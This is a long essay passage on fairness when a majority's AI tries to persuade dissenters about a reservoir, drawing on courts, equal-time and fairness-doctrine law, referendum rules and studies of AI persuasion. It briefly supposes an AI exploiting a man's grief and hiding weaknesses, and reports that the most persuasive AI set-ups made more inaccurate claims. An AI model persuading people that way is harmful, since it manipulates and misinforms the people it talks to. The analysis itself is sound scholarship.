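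Every one of these defendants had a lawyer. The private lawyers received a flat fee for preparation, which was $2,000 if the case went to trial, regardless of how many hours they worked. They had to ask a judge for money to hire experts, and nothing limited how many cases they took. Public defenders had salaries, worked in pairs with investigators, and had their own budget for experts. Checking only whether each side had an advocate would have missed these differences. A society might make the same mistake with AI if it gave dissenters the same model as the majority but not the same data or computing time.

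The study compares two kinds of defence lawyer and shows that outcomes in very serious cases depend a good deal on who argues them, though it cannot show which sentences were right. Anderson and Heaton call this dependence "noise", because on nearly any theory of punishment a murderer's sentence should not depend on his lawyer. The same objection applies to the agreement of the 20.

Equally good lawyers would not remove every advantage. In a 1974 article, the American legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished "repeat players", such as insurers and landlords, from "one-shotters", who may go to court only once. A repeat player knows the officials, can spread the cost of expertise over many cases, and can accept losing some of them. If a case looks likely to set a bad precedent, it can settle, and fight a more promising one to the end. Galanter thought that better lawyers would give one-shotters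 limited help, and that one-shotters would gain more by organising into groups that could act as repeat players.

The majority's AI is a repeat player in this sense. By its twentieth conversation about the reservoir, it could have a record of which argument swayed the first 19 people, while each dissenter is hearing the case for the first time. Twenty separate advocates of equal skill would not make up for that, but one advocate working for all 20 dissenters, or 20 that shared information from their conversations, might. The public defenders in Philadelphia had a similar advantage over the appointed lawyers, whom Anderson and Heaton describe as more isolated.

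Courts also offer evidence on whether advocates make losing easier to accept. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, two of the researchers behind the experiment with law students, reported that people tended to rate adversarial procedures as fairer than ones in which the judge controlled the evidence, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker attributed this to the parties' control over how their case was presented. That supports the argument from acceptance, but perhaps only for advocates who take instructions. If an AI decides by itself what to say about the valley, the man who grew up there may feel no more in control than before. In the 1973 experiment, students who worked for a client also rated their own behaviour as less fair and more biased than neutral students rated theirs.

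AI may now change the balance between litigants. Papadaki (2025), in *Can AI Empower the Rule of Law?*, observes that debate about AI and the rule of law has focused on due process, meaning whether procedures that use AI are fair and accurate. She argues that large language models could also make citizens more equal, by giving a voice to people who until now could do little more than vote and by informing those without much time or money. Her argument concerns citizens in general and does not address cases where a prosecutor has a better model than the defence. In the libel case, a current model could have searched 40,000 pages for Steel and Morris and prepared their questions for the witnesses, giving them a much more reasonable opportunity to present their case. But McDonald's would have had a model too, along with its lawyers and experts, so the disadvantage might have been just as substantial.

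### How persuading a dissenter differs from a trial

In a trial, the person who decides is not one of the parties. A dissenter is both party and judge, because the majority's AI argues against her view and she has to judge the argument. Courts forbid people to judge their own cases because the decision binds their opponents. That reason doesn't apply to the dissenter, who decides only what she herself believes, and any bias towards her existing view gives her some protection. The problem is what the other side may do to influence her. A lawyer who spent an evening alone with a judge, asking about her childhood and adapting his case to her answers, would be committing serious misconduct, even if the opposing lawyer got an evening too. Courts generally insist that each side hear what the other tells the judge, so that it can reply. Equal advocates would not meet that standard if each spoke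 to the dissenter in private, but they would if her own advocate could follow the whole conversation.

A judge also has to listen. Fuller points out that someone campaigning in an election has no assurance of being heard, even where a rule gives him equal time on television. A judge who sleeps through the arguments does something wrong, but a voter who falls asleep in front of the television does not. An answering advocate has the same problem with a dissenter who never consults it, and a campaigning advocate has it 80 times over.

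Another difference is that a lawyer's client and audience are different people, while an answering advocate talks to one person who is both. In private, a lawyer owes her client honest advice, including about the weaknesses of the case. In court, she argues for the client and leaves most of those weaknesses for her opponent to point out. If an answering advocate argues like a lawyer in court, it will hide weaknesses in the dissenter's case that a loyal adviser would tell her about. The Philadelphia study suggests how much that could matter. Clients of the public defenders were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, and Anderson and Heaton think this may partly explain their shorter sentences. If so, a good advocate sometimes serves a client best by persuading him to concede part of the case. The woman with the water bill may similarly need to hear that the majority is right about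 the floods. A campaigning advocate avoids this conflict because it can advise the 20 in private and argue for them before the 80.

Lawyers also have duties to the court. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not knowingly lie to a judge or offer evidence that she knows to be false. She usually has no duty to volunteer facts that hurt her client, because she can expect the other side to produce them. But when only one side is present at a hearing, she must tell the judge all the material facts she knows, including those that hurt her client. Lawyers therefore already recognise a remedy for one-sidedness other than parity, which weakens the claim that parity is required. If the 20 had no advocates, the majority's AI could still have a duty to mention the farms and the cost of the dam. However, somebody would have to enforce that duty, as judges can with lawyers, and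 a dissenter may never find out that an AI has broken it.

Judges also exclude some evidence, for instance because it would inflame a jury out of proportion to what it proves. When a lawyer objects to such evidence, the judge rules on it. If an answering advocate objects that the majority's AI is exploiting the man's grief for his childhood home, no judge rules on the objection. The man has to weigh it himself as one more argument, after hearing the appeal to his grief.

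Courts protect the weaker party by restraining the stronger one rather than by relying on equal advocates. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so if two equally good lawyers leave the case evenly balanced, the defendant goes free. American prosecutors must also hand over important evidence that helps the defence, and West German prosecutors, as Lind and colleagues described them in 1973, were less partisan than the defence lawyers they faced. Applied to the reservoir, these rules would put the burden of proof on the majority's AI and require it to disclose the information it has, whatever advocates the 20 have. Steel and Morris bore the burden of proof, so even an excellent lawyer would have had to prove that the leaflet was true.

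When a court gets something wrong, the loser can appeal. In the McDonald's libel case, where the judgments ran to more than 1,100 pages, the Court of Appeal could check the first judge's reasons. It decided several points in the campaigners' favour and reduced the damages. A dissenter who changes her mind leaves no similar record of reasons to check, and she is unlikely to want an appeal once she has been persuaded.

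Finally, some questions are unsuited to a contest between two sides, even in court. Fuller calls them "polycentric", because each part of the answer affects all the others. His example is a collection of paintings left to two museums in equal shares. If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and another painting more, so there is no single issue for lawyers to argue. He thinks people settle such questions better by negotiating or by putting someone in charge. Planning a reservoir is partly like this. The height of the dam affects which farms are flooded, which affects the compensation, which affects everyone's bills. If one AI argues for the dam and an equally capable one argues against it, perhaps neither will mention that a lower dam would spare most of the farms.

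## What do equal-time rules and the rules of fair debate show?

A trial has a judge or jury whose job is to listen to both sides. Public debate usually has no such listener, so people who wanted it to be fair have made rules for the speakers, or for whoever controls their access to an audience. Debaters follow some of these rules voluntarily, while others are laws. The history of those laws shows how stations, campaigners and governments act when they have to treat rival sides equally.

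### The rules of fair debate

Formal debates usually give both sides equal speaking time and a chance to answer each other, and require them to defend what they assert. The 20 opponents of the reservoir have none of these protections. The majority's AI can talk to the woman with the water bill for three hours without anyone replying, and if she doubts its savings figure, she has to check it herself.

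In *A code of conduct for reasonable discussants*, the argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst (2010) set out ten rules for people who want to resolve a disagreement by reasoning, and count any breach as a fallacy. The freedom rule forbids people to stop each other from stating or doubting a view. The burden-of-proof rule requires anyone who states a view to defend it on request. Under the relevance rule, people may defend a view only with arguments about that view, so the majority's AI could not win over the man from the valley by appealing to his grief for his childhood home. The closure rule requires people to withdraw a view they have failed to defend, and to drop their doubts about one that someone has defended successfully.

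Two people share the burden of proof only if both have stated a view. A dissenter who claims that the dam would ruin the valley has to defend that claim, but one who merely doubts that the dam is worth the money doesn't have to defend anything. A very capable AI could easily shift the burden to her by asking for a better plan, and an advocate could point out that she doesn't have to offer one.

The majority's AI would have trouble with the closure rule because it has no authority to withdraw the view of the 80, whereas the dissenter can give up her doubts immediately. *Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice* explains that the theory treats every outcome as provisional, since people may start a new discussion once the old one has ended. However, a new discussion will only happen if someone wants to start it.

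None of the ten rules requires people to be equally good at arguing. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst treat ability separately, as one of the background conditions that must hold for the rules to work. People must be able to reason competently, and neither side should have power over the other. Equal AI advocates would help meet those conditions, but two equally able advocates could still break all ten rules.

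### Equal time for candidates

The best-known American law on equal access is Section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Candidates for public office*. If a radio or television station lets one candidate use its airwaves, it must offer equal opportunities to every other candidate for the same office, and it may not censor what candidates say. People call this the equal-time rule, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, asks for comparable time and placement, not an identical number of minutes. For example, a station that gave one candidate ten minutes in the evening could not offer her rival ten minutes at 3 a.m.

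The rival has to claim the time himself. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's guide, *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply To Talk Shows* (2026), the station doesn't have to notify him. It only has to record the appearance in a public file, and he then has seven days to claim the time. A small campaign may miss its chance if it lacks the staff to check those files every day.

In 1959 Lar Daly, a perennial candidate running for mayor of Chicago, demanded equal time because local television news had shown film of the sitting mayor. The FCC agreed with him. Broadcasters protested that they could no longer cover elections, and within months Congress exempted bona fide newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries and live coverage of news events from the equal-time rule. In 1960 Congress suspended the rule for presidential and vice-presidential nominees, so the networks could broadcast the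 debates between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon without inviting the minor candidates.

The exemption for news interviews became politically contested in 2026. The FCC had long read it broadly enough to cover entertainment programmes such as *The Tonight Show* (Terry and Ugland, 2026, *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule*). In January the FCC (2026) announced that its 2006 decision about *The Tonight Show* applied only to that programme, and that it had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show qualified. To qualify, a show must be regularly scheduled and controlled by the broadcaster or an independent producer, and its producers must choose guests because they are newsworthy, not to help or harm a candidate.

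A count by the Media Research Center, a conservative group, supported the case for acting. It found 31 Democrats and no Republican elected officials on late-night shows in the second half of 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions*. But the notice addressed only television, and NewscastStudio's *FCC’s selective enforcement of equal time rule raises questions about political motivations* (2026) points out that conservatives dominate talk radio and regularly interview Republican candidates there. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman and an ally of President Trump, replied that he had seen no similar misreading of precedents in radio. Wiley Rein thought the guidance would apply equally to radio.

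Someone would also have to apply an equal-access rule for AI, for instance by deciding whether the majority's AI was persuading people or only informing them. If the 80 choose that person, the 20 have reason to worry about her decisions, however well the rule is written.

The FCC then investigated the ABC talk show *The View*. ABC answered that the FCC had classified the show as news in 2002. Noveck (2026) reports in *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'* that ABC also argued the government may not force broadcasters to give airtime to guests they did not choose. In May the FCC (2026) asked the public whether the show qualified as news and whether the equal-time law was constitutional.

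Meanwhile the show complied in a simpler way, by avoiding candidates. *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* (Tani, 2026) reports that it had been booking fewer of them since February, and NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that it stopped hosting them altogether in the months before the autumn elections. Section 315 permits this because it does not require a station to put any candidate on the air, though another provision requires stations to give or sell reasonable access to candidates for federal office. Other stations had already reacted similarly. *Political Broadcasts and Equal Opportunity*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, says that many stations avoid political programmes because of the rule, and that from the late 1960s through the 1980s many refused to show Ronald Reagan's films in case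 his opponents demanded free time.

The equal-time rule may not have been ABC's only reason. The FCC had also ordered an early review of the network's broadcast licences. A federal judge blocked the review in November, finding that it was probably retaliation for speech. Her order did not affect the equal-time rule, and she declined to ban the FCC more broadly from pressuring ABC over its editorial choices, as CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses after network alleged retaliation* reports.

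So a rule of equality can lead to silence on both sides. This is plainly a failure in broadcasting, because voters learn less, but less clearly one for AI advocates. If the 80 switched off their AI to avoid providing an equal one for the 20, the 20 could no longer complain of one-sided persuasion. But the silence would still favor the 80, who would presumably win the vote 80 to 20, and the 20 would have lost the campaigning advocate that might have changed the result.

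### The fairness doctrine and the right of reply

In 1949 the FCC adopted a broader policy, later known as the fairness doctrine. Stations had to cover controversial public issues and give opposing views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. They did not have to give each side equal time, and they generally chose who would speak for the other side. From 1963, if one side had paid for its time and the other could not afford to, the station had to carry the reply for free.

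In 1967 the FCC applied the doctrine to cigarettes, deciding that stations carrying cigarette commercials must also broadcast a significant number of anti-smoking messages. Health groups got at most about one message for every three commercials, yet smoking per person fell while the messages ran. The economist James Hamilton (1972) estimated that the messages reduced smoking by more than the commercials increased it. Congress banned cigarette commercials from radio and television starting in 1971. Stations no longer had to carry the anti-smoking messages, most of which disappeared, and smoking rose again for a while.

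The anti-smoking side needed no more than a third as much airtime as the cigarette companies because its message was much stronger. A rule about time gives both sides access to an audience, but it does not make them equally persuasive. If the majority's AI and the man's own advocate each get an hour with him, one may still sway him far more than the other. That difference is welcome if it comes from better reasons, but it is a problem if it arises because one advocate is more skilled.

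The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC (1969). A radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, had broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook and then refused to give him free time to reply. The Court sided with Cook. It reasoned that because there were fewer frequencies than people who wanted to broadcast, the government could require those who had one to share it, and that the public's interest in hearing different views came before the broadcaster's wishes.

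Five years later, in Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974), the same court struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right of reply in newspapers that attacked them. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader, had wanted the *Miami Herald* to print his answers to its editorials against his campaign for the state legislature. The Court held that the law interfered with editors' judgement and might lead them to avoid controversy.

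AI resembles both newspapers and broadcasting. Anyone can publish an argument or pay to use an ordinary AI model, much as anyone could in principle start a newspaper. But only a few companies can build the most capable models, which makes those models more like radio frequencies. If scarcity justifies compulsory access, the case for equal access is strongest when the majority has a model that dissenters cannot buy.

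In 1985 the FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine was discouraging stations from covering controversial issues. Congress tried to write the doctrine into law in 1987, but President Reagan vetoed the bill, and the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine later that year. Hazlett and Sosa (1997) found that news and talk formats became much more common on radio after the repeal. This fits the FCC's explanation, although music was also moving from AM to FM at the time, which left AM stations looking for something else to broadcast. Listeners got more political argument, but much of the new talk radio was one-sided.

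### Public money and airtime in referendums

A referendum normally has only two answers, which makes equality between sides easier to define. In 1995 the Irish government set aside £500,000 of public money to promote a Yes vote in a referendum on allowing divorce. Patricia McKenna, a Green politician, sued. A week before the vote, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not spend public money on only one side, because this was unfair to citizens who disagreed. The Yes side still won, by about 9,000 votes out of 1.6 million.

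The state broadcaster, RTÉ, had also given the Yes side roughly four times as much time as the No side for uncontested broadcasts, in which a campaign speaks without anyone answering. It had given much of this time to political parties, nearly all of which supported divorce. Anthony Coughlan, an academic and campaigner, complained, and in 2000 the Supreme Court held that the division was unfair. RTÉ had roughly followed each view's support among elected politicians, whereas the court compared the time given to each answer on the ballot. The same choice arose in dividing 100 hours of AI advocacy between 80 supporters and 20 opponents. The court chose equality between sides, at least for uncontested broadcasts, which are the ones that most resemble a private conversation with a persuasive AI.

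The McKenna ruling fits the reservoir case well if the majority's AI is a public service, because the 20 would then be paying, through their taxes, for a campaign to change their own minds. Irish governments have generally complied with the ruling by funding neither campaign and leaving an independent body to explain the proposal. From 1998 that body also had to publish the arguments for and against, but parliament ended that duty in 2001. Even explaining a proposal neutrally is difficult. In 2012 the Supreme Court found that government material for a referendum on children's rights, which was supposed to be impartial, had favoured a Yes vote.

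Under a law passed in 2000, the Electoral Commission can designate one lead campaign for each answer in a UK referendum. Each gets a public grant of up to £600,000, a free mailing to voters and broadcast airtime. This is close to giving each side an official advocate, but equal grants do less to balance a debate if one side's most powerful supporter can act outside the rule. They did not equalise the campaigns in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Before the strictest limits on official publicity began, the government spent more than £9 million on a leaflet that recommended staying in, and sent it to every household.

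One side can also block the other's support by not applying for its own. In a 2011 referendum on the powers of the Welsh assembly, the main No group did not apply to be a lead campaign. The commission had to designate campaigns for both answers or for neither, so the Yes campaign got no grant either. Parliament changed this for the 2016 EU referendum so that the commission could designate a single side. Without a similar provision, a parity rule for AI would let one dissenter refuse an advocate and so stop the majority from arguing with her. The proposal avoids this problem because it requires only that she have access to an advocate.

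### The case against levelling speech

American courts object to the aim of equalising speech, as well as to particular methods. In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending and rejected the idea that the government may restrict some people's speech to give others a relatively greater voice.

Arizona tried to get round this by paying for more speech. The state gave a fixed sum to each candidate who accepted public funding. If her privately funded opponent and the groups supporting him spent more than that, the state gave her almost a dollar for each extra dollar they spent, up to a cap. He could still spend as much as he liked. But in Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett (2011), the Supreme Court struck the system down 5–4. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that it penalised the privately funded candidate for speaking, since every extra dollar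 he spent also helped his opponent. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the law restricted nobody and produced more speech, and that the candidates who complained had turned down the same subsidy.

A strict parity rule for AI would work much like Arizona's matching funds. Whenever the 80 upgraded their AI, the 20 would get the same upgrade. On Roberts's reasoning, this penalises the 80 for improving their case. On Kagan's, the 80 can still say everything they wanted to, and the only change is that someone answers them. Kagan's view seems more persuasive here because the 80 want the dissenters' agreement to count, and it probably wouldn't count for much if a good reply would have been enough to prevent it.

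The American rulings also leave some room for equal advocates. States may still offer candidates a fixed grant, and the equivalent here would be to give every dissenter a good AI advocate, whatever the majority uses. Freedom of speech protects citizens from the government, so a government that used an AI to convert its opponents could not easily claim that a parity rule violated its own rights. The argument in Buckley is strongest when the 80 are private citizens who bought the AI with their own money.

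Critics reject the Court's reasoning in Buckley. Rawls complained that the Court had ignored the fair value of political liberties. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the decision treats the existing distribution of wealth as natural, although the law helped to create it. In 1948, the philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn had offered an alternative, comparing free speech to a town meeting. The chair limits how long people talk and keeps them to the point, because the meeting is meant to let voters hear everything worth hearing, not to let everyone talk as much as they like.

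European law is closer to Meiklejohn. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld a British ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, by nine votes to eight. The government defended the ban as a way to stop wealthy groups from distorting public debate. But the advertiser was an animal-protection group, so a rule meant to restrain the powerful also blocked an advertisement from campaigners for a minority cause.

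### When the evidence is lopsided

If nearly all the evidence supports one side, giving both sides equal space can mislead people about the facts. Critics of journalism call this false balance. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined a sample of articles about climate change published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. They judged that about 53% gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, although scientists largely agreed that human activity was contributing to it.

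Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read an article that gave claims for a link between vaccines and autism, claims against it, or both, or to read an article about something else. People who read the article with both sides were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. That belief seems to explain much of their uncertainty.

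Koehler (2016) told participants how many economists were on each side of various questions. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. They saw less difference between the questions on which economists largely agreed and those on which they were split than participants who saw only the numbers.

These experiments used short texts, and the speakers could not respond to one another. An advocate for the stronger side could explain why the few dissenting experts are wrong, which might correct some of the false impression. Still, the findings agree with those of the experiment with law students, in which two partisan lawyers made the weaker side look stronger than it was. If 19 out of 20 engineers think the dam is safe, a dissenter who hears one excellent AI on each side may conclude that the engineers disagree.

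A balance rule can instead weight each view by the evidence for it. A journalist can report a minority view while making clear how few experts hold it. Imundo and Rapp (2022) found that statements about the weight of the evidence reduced the effect of false balance on beliefs about climate change. In a 2011 review for the BBC's governing body, the geneticist Steve Jones criticised the broadcaster for applying its impartiality rules too rigidly to science. Under a weighted rule, an AI advocate could still argue that the dam is unsafe, but it would have to tell the dissenter that 19 of the 20 engineers disagree.

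Weighting by evidence weakens one of parity's main attractions, that nobody has to judge the arguments. Somebody must now judge the weight of the evidence, and the majority may be tempted to describe its own opinion as the consensus. Weighting is most defensible for questions that experts can answer, such as whether the dam would hold. Experts cannot tell the 20 whether cheaper water is worth the loss of a valley, and on that question giving both sides equal advocates does not create a false impression of scientific disagreement.

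### Who counts as a side

Someone also has to decide how many sides there are. In a 1970 case that Justia reprints, a candidate for the US Senate in Ohio argued that everyone seeking the seat should count as his rival, including those seeking the Republican and Democratic nominations. The FCC disagreed because it treats each party's primary as a separate contest, so an interview with one Democrat entitles the other Democrats to equal time but not a candidate of another party. The news exemptions have also put minor candidates at a disadvantage. In its January notice, the FCC quotes an older ruling that Congress wanted more public attention for major candidates, while still assuring minor ones reasonable opportunities for airtime.

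The 20 may also disagree among themselves. Suppose 12 of them want no dam, six want a lower dam, and two would accept the dam if the farmers received more money. If all 20 share one advocate with half of the time, the 12 will probably decide what it says, and it may never make the case for a lower dam. If each of the four positions, including the majority's, gets equal time, the 20 get three-quarters of it, which gives people a reason to split into smaller groups. Dividing the time in proportion to each group's size would leave the two who want more compensation with 2% of it.

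Existing rules determine the sides in different ways, none of them neutral. Irish referendum law takes the sides from the ballot, so whoever writes the question has already ruled out a lower dam. The UK's Electoral Commission chooses the applicant that best represents each answer. In 2016 it had to choose between rival Leave groups that disagreed about how to campaign, and the losers got no grant. Under the fairness doctrine, the station chose which views to present. Each method requires somebody to decide which disagreements matter, and a majority that controls the decision can pick the opponents it prefers to face.

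The problem mostly doesn't arise for answering advocates. Each of the 20 can have her own copy of the same AI model arguing for her position, even if nobody else holds it, because only she has to listen to it. A campaigning advocate has to compete for the attention of the 80, who will not listen to 20 different cases against the reservoir. If they hear only one, which one they hear may matter more than how well the AI argues it.

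## What would have to be equal, and could anyone tell?

Broadcasters can measure equal airtime with a clock, but there is no comparable measure for AI advocates. Two advocates can be equal in one respect and unequal in another, so requiring one "as capable as the majority's" is vague until the requirement specifies which respects count. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes three dimensions in which people's AI agents can be unequal: availability, quality and quantity. The paper considers agents that shop, negotiate and deal with officials as well as agents that argue, and persuasion adds a few more dimensions.

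| Part of parity | What it covers | How the 20 could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether a person can get an advocate and make use of it | The woman with the water bill has a login but doesn't know what to ask |
| Quality | How well one advocate reasons, how reliable it is, and what data and tools it has | Their advocate has never seen the hydrological survey |
| Number | How many agents each side runs | The majority has 50 agents looking for replies, and each dissenter has one |
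| Throughput | How much argument an advocate can deliver in a given time | Their advocate makes two points while the other makes ten |
| Knowledge of the listener | What the advocate knows about the person it is talking to | Their campaigning advocate knows nothing about the 80 |
| Reach | How many people hear the advocate | The 80 ignore its invitations |
| Order of speaking | Who goes first and who has the last word | The majority's AI always comes back with another reply |
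| Loyalty | Whether the advocate pursues its client's aims | Their advocate goes easy on the majority |

Sharp and colleagues treat throughput as part of quality. They also point out that people with access to an AI model still need additional software, connections to other systems and some expertise to set up a working agent.

Extra agents can make up for lower quality, especially if they use different models or tools. But very similar agents do overlapping work, so each new one adds less. The majority's 50 agents would therefore be much less than 50 times as useful as one.

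Having more AIs on one side can also sway people, even if the extra AIs add no arguments. Sasaki (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had people talk with an AI persuader and a second AI that it was supposedly also trying to convince. People changed their attitudes more when the second AI was persuaded and less when it wasn't. An answering advocate that joined the woman's conversation and stayed unconvinced might likewise protect her from being swayed, even if its arguments were poor.

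The order of speaking matters too, at least to an AI judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four AI models debate 145 moral and political questions. In one format, the second debater could read the first one's latest argument before replying and had the last word. The second debater won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. A dissenter who consults her own advocate after talking to the majority's AI gives her advocate this advantage, but it passes to the majority's AI if that AI contacts her again.

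### What makes one advocate more persuasive

Some of these inequalities matter much more than others. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 adults in the UK about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. The average set-up shifted opinion by 9.4 points, compared with a control group. The experimenters then estimated how much various changes added:

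| What changed | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models only) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, not just to be as persuasive as possible | 2.3 |
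| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size. They differed in post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

These results are fairly encouraging for dissenters who can't get the largest model. When Hackenburg and colleagues added the system for choosing between drafts to a small model that anyone can download, its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. However, the majority can use the same methods. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Dissenters who catch up by copying the most persuasive methods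 may therefore get an advocate that misinforms them more.

The small effect of knowing the listener seems to conflict with an earlier experiment by Salvi and colleagues. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 with personal information about its audience had 81.2% higher odds of persuading people than humans without that information. But this comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much the information contributed. The Levers study isolates the effect of the information, but its models were given only people's initial opinions, their reasons and a few facts such as age and party. An AI that has talked to the man from the valley every evening for a month would have far more information about him, and nobody has measured how much more persuasive that would make it.

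Models from different companies also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four models on 6,157 people in November 2025. Each model argued against the participant's existing view on either the US minimum wage or college fees for undocumented immigrants. Compared with a control group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over an extra 18.7% of people, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. If the 20 dissenters resembled these participants, about four would change their minds after one conversation each with Claude, and about two after one with Grok. The averages are imprecise because effects varied between issues, but the gap between Claude and Grok was clear on the minimum wage alone.

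Newer models have since replaced all four, but the finding about instructions probably matters more for parity. When told simply to persuade, GPT-5 won over 20.4% and Claude 17.4%. When told to rely on information, GPT-5 fell to 11.0% and Claude rose to 20.3%. A rule that gave both sides identical instructions could therefore nearly halve one side's persuasive power, and which of the two models persuades better depends on how people instruct them.

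Two advocates who are equally good at changing opinions may also be unequal at getting people to act on them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used AI to persuade people to sign real petitions. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, they found almost no correlation (0.05) between the AI's effect on support for a petition and its effect on signing. Fifteen is a small sample for this estimate, but a second study of eight strategies found no significant correlation either. There, arguing from information about the issue was the best way to change opinions and the worst way to get signatures. So if the decision on the reservoir depends on who turns up at a planning hearing, a parity test based on opinions could mislead the 20.

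### Being heard and being believed

Nearly all of these experiments paid people to take part. Outside an experiment, an advocate has to find someone who will listen. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) follows the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps: a voter must receive a message before she can accept it.

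They tested the first step with advertisements on Meta's platforms. One advertisement offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot about politics. It reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 wrote the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, a campaigning advocate that advertised to all of the 80 would get fewer than one conversation on average.

Chen and colleagues also estimated that changing one vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. This comparison is fragile because it assumes that advertisements work only 1% as well in real life as in a survey experiment, the lowest guess of the 12 experts they asked, and that chatbots work equally well in both. With the experts' median guess of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per vote. The study is therefore better evidence that it is hard to get people to talk to a chatbot than that chatbots persuade cheaply.

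An advocate's total effect depends on how many people talk to it and what share of them it convinces. Suppose the majority's AI and the campaigning advocate each convince a quarter of the people who talk to them. If all 20 dissenters talk to the majority's AI, five change their minds. If four of the 80 people in the majority talk to the campaigning advocate, one does. The majority gains five people and loses one, even though the two advocates are equally capable.

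It also isn't clear what equal reach would mean. Suppose 80 people are in the majority and 20 dissent. If each side gets 20 conversations, the majority's AI can talk to every dissenter, but the dissenters' advocate can talk to only a quarter of the majority. If everyone instead gets one conversation with the other side's AI, the dissenters' advocate needs 80 conversations and the majority's needs 20. Answering advocates avoid most of this difficulty, since a dissenter doesn't need an advertisement to find her own advocate.

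### Would people notice a weaker advocate?

The most relevant evidence, which comes from bargaining, suggests that dissenters might not complain if the advocates were unequal. In the AI company Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings for them. In December 2025 Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

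Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Participants didn't know how the versions differed. After they answered a survey about all four, Anthropic revealed that one of the all-Opus markets was the real one, and people brought in their goods and exchanged them. The agents in that market had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

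People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each in the mixed markets than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Anthropic warns that Opus may also have been better at finding good opportunities, which would exaggerate the effect on prices. But *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulated bargaining between buyers and sellers, also found large differences between models.

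The participants hardly seemed to notice. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that could easily be due to chance.

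The fairness ratings may be weaker evidence than they look. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, bad deals for Haiku buyers and bad deals for Haiku sellers would push the average in opposite directions and roughly cancel out. The rankings don't have this problem, but 28 people are too few to show that nobody could tell. The participants were also volunteers from the company that made the agents.

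Project Deal doesn't measure how much better one AI would be than another at persuading people, because the agents dealt with each other and no human had to change her mind. It does suggest that people find it hard to judge a representative by the results. Anthropic could see the difference because it had sold the same bicycle more than once and could compare the prices. The woman with the water bill goes through the argument about the reservoir only once, and she has no price to look at because the result is her own opinion.

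The dissenters therefore need a way to secure parity that doesn't rely on their noticing when it is missing. They could swap advocates with the majority as a test, use the same model as the majority, or choose between two advocates the majority has built.

### Swapping the advocates

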